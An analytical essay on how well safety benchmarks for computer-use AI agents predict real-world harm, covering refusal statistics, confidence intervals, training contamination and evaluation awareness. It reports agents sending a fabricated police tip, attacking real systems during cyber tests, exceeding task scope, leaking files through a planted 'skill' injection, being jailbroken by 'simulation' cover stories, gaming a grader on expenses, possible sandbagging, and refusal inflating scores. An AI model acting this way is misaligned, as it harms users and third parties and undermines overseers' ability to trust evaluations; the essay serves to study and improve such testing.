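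In another case, Haiku 4.5 was producing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide. It sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip from someone who claimed to have seen a person matching the description, though the page didn't describe a suspect. From the record, Anthropic believes the model was inventing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam on July 18, but Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28.

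Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the breaches during its cyber evaluations, and found minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the cases it found. The delay in Philadelphia suggests that others could go unnoticed for some time, since a developer can't tell from a completed web form that the model shouldn't have sent it. The cases also don't show how often harm occurs, because Anthropic published them as examples.

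### When the agent did what it was told

An obvious objection to these tests is that some of them penalize an agent for obeying. If a user supplies a link to a gambling site and the agent opens it, the user got what they asked for. A user who asks the agent to forward a particular document may already know that it contains a password. An agent that questioned every such request would be tiresome to work with, and people would turn the questions off or switch to a more obedient product.

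The objection is strongest against OS-BLIND, where following the instruction can be enough to cause the harm. Its 25 tasks on illegal content include links to real gambling and extremist sites, and whether opening such a site harms anyone depends on the country and the user. Ding and colleagues can reply that models produced far less harm when the same tasks came with a stated malicious purpose, so the models already treat these outcomes as ones to avoid. This only partly answers the objection, because a stated malicious purpose is new evidence about the user, and an agent is right to treat a self-declared fraudster differently from an office worker.

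The objection is much weaker against OSGuard, because nobody told the agent to overwrite a file or loosen a permission, and it could have finished the job without doing either. The testers still had to decide what the user would want to protect, and some users wouldn't mind losing an old draft. Siren's strictest measure addresses the objection by excluding any use that a reasonable reading of the task would allow. This is one reason to give the 0.6% to 1.6% more weight than the 21% to 32%, which includes models that only looked.

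AutoElicit is a mixed case because it searches for wording that makes harm more likely, so the wording is partly to blame. Jones and colleagues argue that people can't list every constraint in a request, so a trustworthy agent has to infer the obvious ones. Employers expect the same of human assistants. An employer who asked for one restricted account would be appalled to find that the assistant had opened up the whole machine, and the lack of an explicit prohibition would be a poor excuse.

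The agent also often has information that the user lacks. It can see the password on page four or the misspelled web address, while the user has only typed a sentence and walked away. A fair way to mark these tasks is to ask whether the user would have told the agent to stop after seeing what it saw. The user would almost always have stopped it at the phishing page but may well not have at the gambling site, and a benchmark that includes tasks like the gambling one should report them separately.

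Testers can also check for excessive caution by adding a harmless version of each task, as *SEAM* does for harmful requests. In the harmless version, the letting agency asks its agent to email a tenant's bank details to the accountant who handles the deposits, and the agent should do so. In the harmful version, the email address is one letter off and belongs to a stranger, so the agent should question the request.

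## What the scores do and do not show about real-world risk

The three kinds of test give a developer a refusal rate, several attack success rates and a rate of unintended harm. None of these measures the chance that something will go wrong for a user. An attack success rate of 0.5%, for example, doesn't mean that attackers will take over one agent in 200, because most agents may never face an attack and a few will face a much better one than any in the test.

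### The parts of the risk

The harm that agents do in a month depends on how often they get into situations where harm is possible, how often they then act harmfully, how often safeguards stop them, and how bad the result is when nothing does. If users give the agents N tasks in the month, then

expected harm = N × s × a × (1 − g) × h

Here s is the share of tasks that contain a hazard, such as a harmful request or a planted instruction; a is the share of those tasks in which the agent acts harmfully; g is the share of harmful actions that safeguards stop; and h is the average damage from an action that gets through.

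Suppose letting agencies give computer-use agents a million tasks a month, and one in 1,000 is a dishonest request for tenants' records. An agent that refuses 93.75% of these 1,000 requests accepts about 63. If safeguards stop half of those, about 31 go through.

Only the refusal rate in this example comes from a test, and the share of tasks that are dishonest requests matters more. If that share were one in 100, about 310 dishonest requests would go through each month, compared with about one every three months if it were one in 100,000. No published figure shows which is closer to the truth.

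Nearly all the tests in the earlier sections measure a. Those run with safeguards both on and off also measure part of g. For example, VentureBeat reports that the stronger attacker eventually took over Claude Opus 4.6 in 11 of 14 desktop scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and in eight (57.1%) with them. Such tests leave out slower protections, such as banning an account or noticing a pattern across several sessions.

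Pre-release tests can't measure s, because the product has no customers yet. A developer can estimate it from earlier models' traffic. Anthropic, for instance, bases its single-message election requests on patterns from real use, but doesn't publish how common those patterns are. The old rate may not hold for a new model. Criminals look for an agent that will help them, so a more permissive model could attract more harmful requests.

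Most benchmarks record only whether harm occurred, not how severe it was. Deleting an old draft and emailing every tenant's passport scan to a stranger would each count as one harmful run. Capability tests give some idea of how severe the harm could be. In Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns, a version of Opus 5 with less training in refusal scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 at discouraging voters and 26 at stirring up social divisions. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need a lot of human direction. The released model refused these tasks, so the scores indicate the possible damage if someone got past its refusals.

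### How precise the scores are

Opus 5 refused an average of 105 of 112 harmful desktop tasks (93.75%). Another 112 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The usual textbook formula works badly for rates close to 100%, so statisticians often use Wilson's method instead. If p is the true refusal rate, the interval contains every p for which

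|0.9375 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 112)

This gives a range of roughly 88% to 97%, so the agent might accept anywhere from 3% to 12% of such tasks, a fourfold difference.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, so the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. Tasks written by one team often aren't independent. If the 112 tasks consisted of 28 groups of four near-identical ones, and the agent always responded the same way to all four tasks in a group, there would be only 28 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 79% to 98%. Running each task with and without thinking doesn't add much independent evidence, since both runs use the same task.

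The browser test of Opus 5 needs a different calculation because no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. If the true share of vulnerable scenarios is p, the chance of finding none in n scenarios is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on p is 3/129, or about 2.3%.

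The result is compatible with as many as one in 43 scenarios being vulnerable. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks. Counting the 1,290 individual attempts instead of scenarios would not justify a lower limit, because successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios.

| Result for Opus 5 | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
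| Harmful desktop tasks refused | 105 of 112 | 93.75% | 88% to 97% |
| Browser scenarios with a successful attack, no safeguards | 11 of 129 | 8.5% | 5% to 15% |
| Browser scenarios with a successful attack, auto mode | 0 of 129 | 0% | up to 2.3% |
| Desktop scenarios with a successful attack, no safeguards | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 1% to 31% |

The last row is the most relevant to operating-system misuse and by far the least precise. Fourteen scenarios are enough to show a large improvement over an older model, but too few to estimate reliably how many desktop situations are vulnerable.

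Even a narrow interval would apply only to tasks and attacks like those in the test. People wrote the 112 tasks, but the calculation treats them as a random sample from a larger collection that doesn't exist. The interval estimates how much the score would change if the same people wrote more tasks in the same way. It doesn't account for types of fraud they didn't think of.

An upper limit on the attack success rate applies only to the attacker used in the test. With thinking on, Opus 4.5 resisted the original attacker in all 14 desktop scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 19% under the exact version of the rule-of-three calculation. The stronger attacker then succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios.

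### Where real use differs from the test

Published scores can overstate a product's real-world risk when testers switch off its safeguards or let attackers practise on the exact scenario.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Testers usually run a model with a particular set of tools and standing instructions, and customers may change both. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat app made Opus 5 better at handling harmful requests. A company that builds an agent on the bare model has no such instructions unless it writes them. According to Help Net Security, when Anthropic tested the smaller Haiku 5.5 without standing instructions, it did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons but better on several other subjects. Anthropic advises outside developers to add their own safeguards.

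The scores also depend on which tasks a test includes. CUAHarm includes a request to switch off a firewall, which does not clearly fit any of the three areas that Anthropic's desktop test covers. Anthropic also used the same 112 tasks for Opus 5 as for Sonnet 5. This makes the two models easier to compare, but criminals change their methods, and a fixed set of tasks may miss new ones.

Attackers don't give up after one refusal. VentureBeat describes a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in finding problems, and the test didn't involve desktop tasks. Still, the gap is so large that a refusal rate from single requests is a poor guide to what a persistent user could get.

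These differences don't cancel out, because they affect different people. An ordinary customer with every protection switched on is probably safer than the scores suggest. A company that uses the model without those protections to process email from strangers, or the potential victim of a patient criminal, may be in more danger than the scores suggest.

### When training resembles the test

A score is also less informative if the model was trained on the test's tasks or similar ones. The plainest case is contamination, where the test's own tasks end up in the training data and the model learns the answers. Training on new tasks that closely resemble the test's may make the model safer in some situations, but it makes the score a worse guide to the model's behaviour in all others.

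In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to use a computer safely. Their software generates ordinary desktop tasks in OSWorld's format and makes a second version of each with a hazard added. The user's request stays the same, and the agent can still finish the task without triggering the hazard. The hazards are pop-ups, misleading text on the screen, phishing pages, stray credentials, and malicious instructions in notes or files.

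The model learned from examples of ordinary work, examples of avoiding a hazard and carrying on, and examples of refusing. It then trained on more ordinary tasks through reinforcement learning. This final stage raised the share of OSWorld tasks it completed from 49.72% to 54.17%, but slightly lowered how often it avoided harm on OS-BLIND, the benchmark of innocent requests that lead to trouble, from 66.30% to 64.30%.

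Training an agent on newly generated tasks is sensible, and it is different from copying the test. But the training tasks and OS-BLIND both use pop-ups and phishing pages, and both run on OSWorld's desktop. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle these hazards in this setting, but weaker evidence that it would notice other errors, such as being about to email the wrong tenant's lease.

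Kang and colleagues also found that the refusal examples produced most of the gain on OS-BLIND, while the examples of continuing safely mainly helped the agent keep getting work done. Since OS-BLIND gives no credit for finishing the user's job, an agent can raise its score by refusing more. How much the 64.30% shows about real-world risk therefore depends partly on how closely the refusal examples resemble the benchmark's tasks.

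Large developers face the same problem with their own tests. Anthropic says it tries to keep its alignment tests, such as the 129 browser scenarios, separate from training, but outsiders can't easily check this. A developer that learns of a new failure from an incident is also tempted to both train against it and test for it. Anthropic added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests for Opus 5.5. To tell whether a model has learned a general lesson, a developer needs to keep some kinds of incident out of training entirely, not just a few examples of each kind.

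### When the model suspects a test

An agent may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Its score then measures how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking, and it may be less careful in real use.

The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested is to count how often it mentions the possibility. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 for willingness to sabotage safety research, the model mentioned a possible test in 9.8% of runs. The institute attributed this low rate mainly to new methods for making its test environments realistic. In Anthropic's own audit, Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't know why.

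But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The institute also showed models pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Correctly told real use from a synthetic copy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |

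Opus 5 rarely brought up whether it was being tested, but when asked, it could nearly always tell tests from real use. Being asked prompts the model to look for clues, which it may not do during ordinary work. The institute still concluded that it couldn't be confident that good results in its tests would carry over to real use.

Anthropic has tried using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt. It wrote in its reasoning that it would count both and mention the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap. The descriptions may be wrong, and these came from an early snapshot, but they suggest that counting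 only the suspicions a model writes down misses some of them.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises the system card for Mythos 5.2, which gives the newest figures on test awareness. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed records from Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

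These figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is cheema's main complaint and a fair one. Anthropic has acknowledged, according to Help Net Security, that the 5.2 models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The acknowledgement is honest, but it doesn't help a customer decide how much to discount a score.

Even a small drop in refusals outside testing could matter a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 94 of 100 harmful tasks in a test, but would have accepted 10 of those 94 if it hadn't suspected it was being tested. In real use it would accept 16 tasks instead of 6. That would lower its refusal rate by only about a tenth but more than double the number of harmful tasks it accepts.

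Agents that think they are being tested don't always score better. In the cyber evaluations, some agents attacked real systems partly because they had decided that nothing around them was real. A model that treats a test as a harmless game may look more dangerous than it would be on a customer's desktop, or it may make the same mistake there. Testers can run two versions of a task that differ only in how realistic they look. If the agent behaves the same way in both, testers can trust its score more.

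Evaluation awareness could also affect the tests that estimate how much damage a model could do. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic checked 850 records from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 5 and related snapshots and found little sign of this. But its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that could hide its awareness might also hide sandbagging.

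### What happened after release

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

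Anthropic's August 2025 addendum for Opus 4.1 shows that the company was already testing whether its agents refused malicious requests. But tests with plainly malicious requests would not have predicted this campaign, because the hackers deliberately avoided making such requests. Many of their requests probably looked more like the permitted ones in tests such as Anthropic's Claude Code evaluation, which treats checking a website for vulnerabilities as legitimate work. A model that refused every malicious prompt and helped with every permitted one could still be useful to these hackers.

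Release tests also don't measure how well a developer can detect and stop misuse after release. In this campaign, Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about 10 days and banned the accounts it identified. This limited the damage, but the hackers had already broken into some of their targets. Claude's mistakes also limited the damage, since it sometimes invented credentials or claimed to have stolen secret information that was already public. A more capable model would probably make fewer of those mistakes, so it could do more harm even if it accepted harmful requests at the same rate.

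The hackers who used Cursor against seven companies in August 2026 relied on a similar story, persuading the agent that the break-in was a simulation. Anthropic's behavioural audit already measured whether a model accepts claims of permission that it can't check. But the audit's score, on a scale from 1 to 10, doesn't estimate how many real hackers will succeed with such a claim, and a result for a Claude model may not hold inside Cursor, which has its own harness and offers models from several developers.

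Researchers found a problem with planted instructions before any criminal was reported to have done so. VentureBeat reports that PromptArmor's attack came days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in early 2026. The firm hid its instruction in a file that looked like a "skill", a document that teaches the agent how to do something, and Claude sent out confidential files without asking for approval.

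Opus 4.5 had passed a desktop test that covered 14 scenarios in a testing harness. PromptArmor attacked a new product, which had its own way of loading files and its own list of permitted internet addresses. The stronger attacker's later success suggests that testers could have measured the model's weakness in advance, but the permitted address was a fault in the product.

Unintended harm is harder to track after release, since a user who loses a file may never report it. The best public evidence comes from developers' own testing and internal use. Some of the unintended actions Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House. Anthropic plans to publish such reports more often, which would help outsiders compare test results with what agents actually do.

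On July 24, 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "very low" in the card for Opus 5, based partly on thousands of simulated scenarios. On September 1, it raised the rating to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because a handful of real incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

Published cases can't show how often harm occurs, though. Threat reports include only what a company detected and decided to disclose, and they rarely give the number of similar attempts that failed or of tasks the agents completed without trouble, so a report with two cases could mean that misuse is rare or that monitoring is poor.

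### Why the tests are still useful

Developers don't claim that these scores are rates of real-world harm. Anthropic warns that the absolute numbers in its behavioural audit depend on the mix of scenarios and are often hard to interpret. It considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

Comparisons between models are easier to defend because many of the problems above affect both models. For example, if the 112 desktop tasks are too blunt, that affects the scores of both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 refused 12 percentage points more of the tasks than Opus 4.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points if we treat the two results as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could explain the difference between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, whose refusal rates differ by about one task.

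Tests can also show improvement in a product line. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9% of harmful computer-use requests and 66.6% of malicious coding requests, compared with about 82.6% and 84.3% for Haiku 5.5. These rates don't show how many criminals each model will help, but they give a buyer concerned about misuse a clear reason to prefer the newer model.

Developers can use the same comparisons to catch a decline before it reaches customers. thezvi noted that the card for Opus 4.8 showed some backsliding on prompt injection and computer use, and Opus 5 then improved on both. The card for Opus 5.5 also showed its lower refusal rate on the day of release. Anthropic, which publishes no pass mark, released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 despite these declines, but customers could read the cards and add their own protections.

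Another advantage of the adaptive injection tests is that their attacker is better placed than most people who send malicious emails to letting agencies. If that attacker fails in 13 of 14 scenarios, a weaker one using similar methods will probably fail in those 13 too.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to compare models. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, so the audit may overstate one model's safety more than the other's. A newer model could score better because it is safer or because it is better at recognising tests. Until developers measure how much awareness changes behaviour, a small improvement from one model to the next is weak evidence that users are safer.
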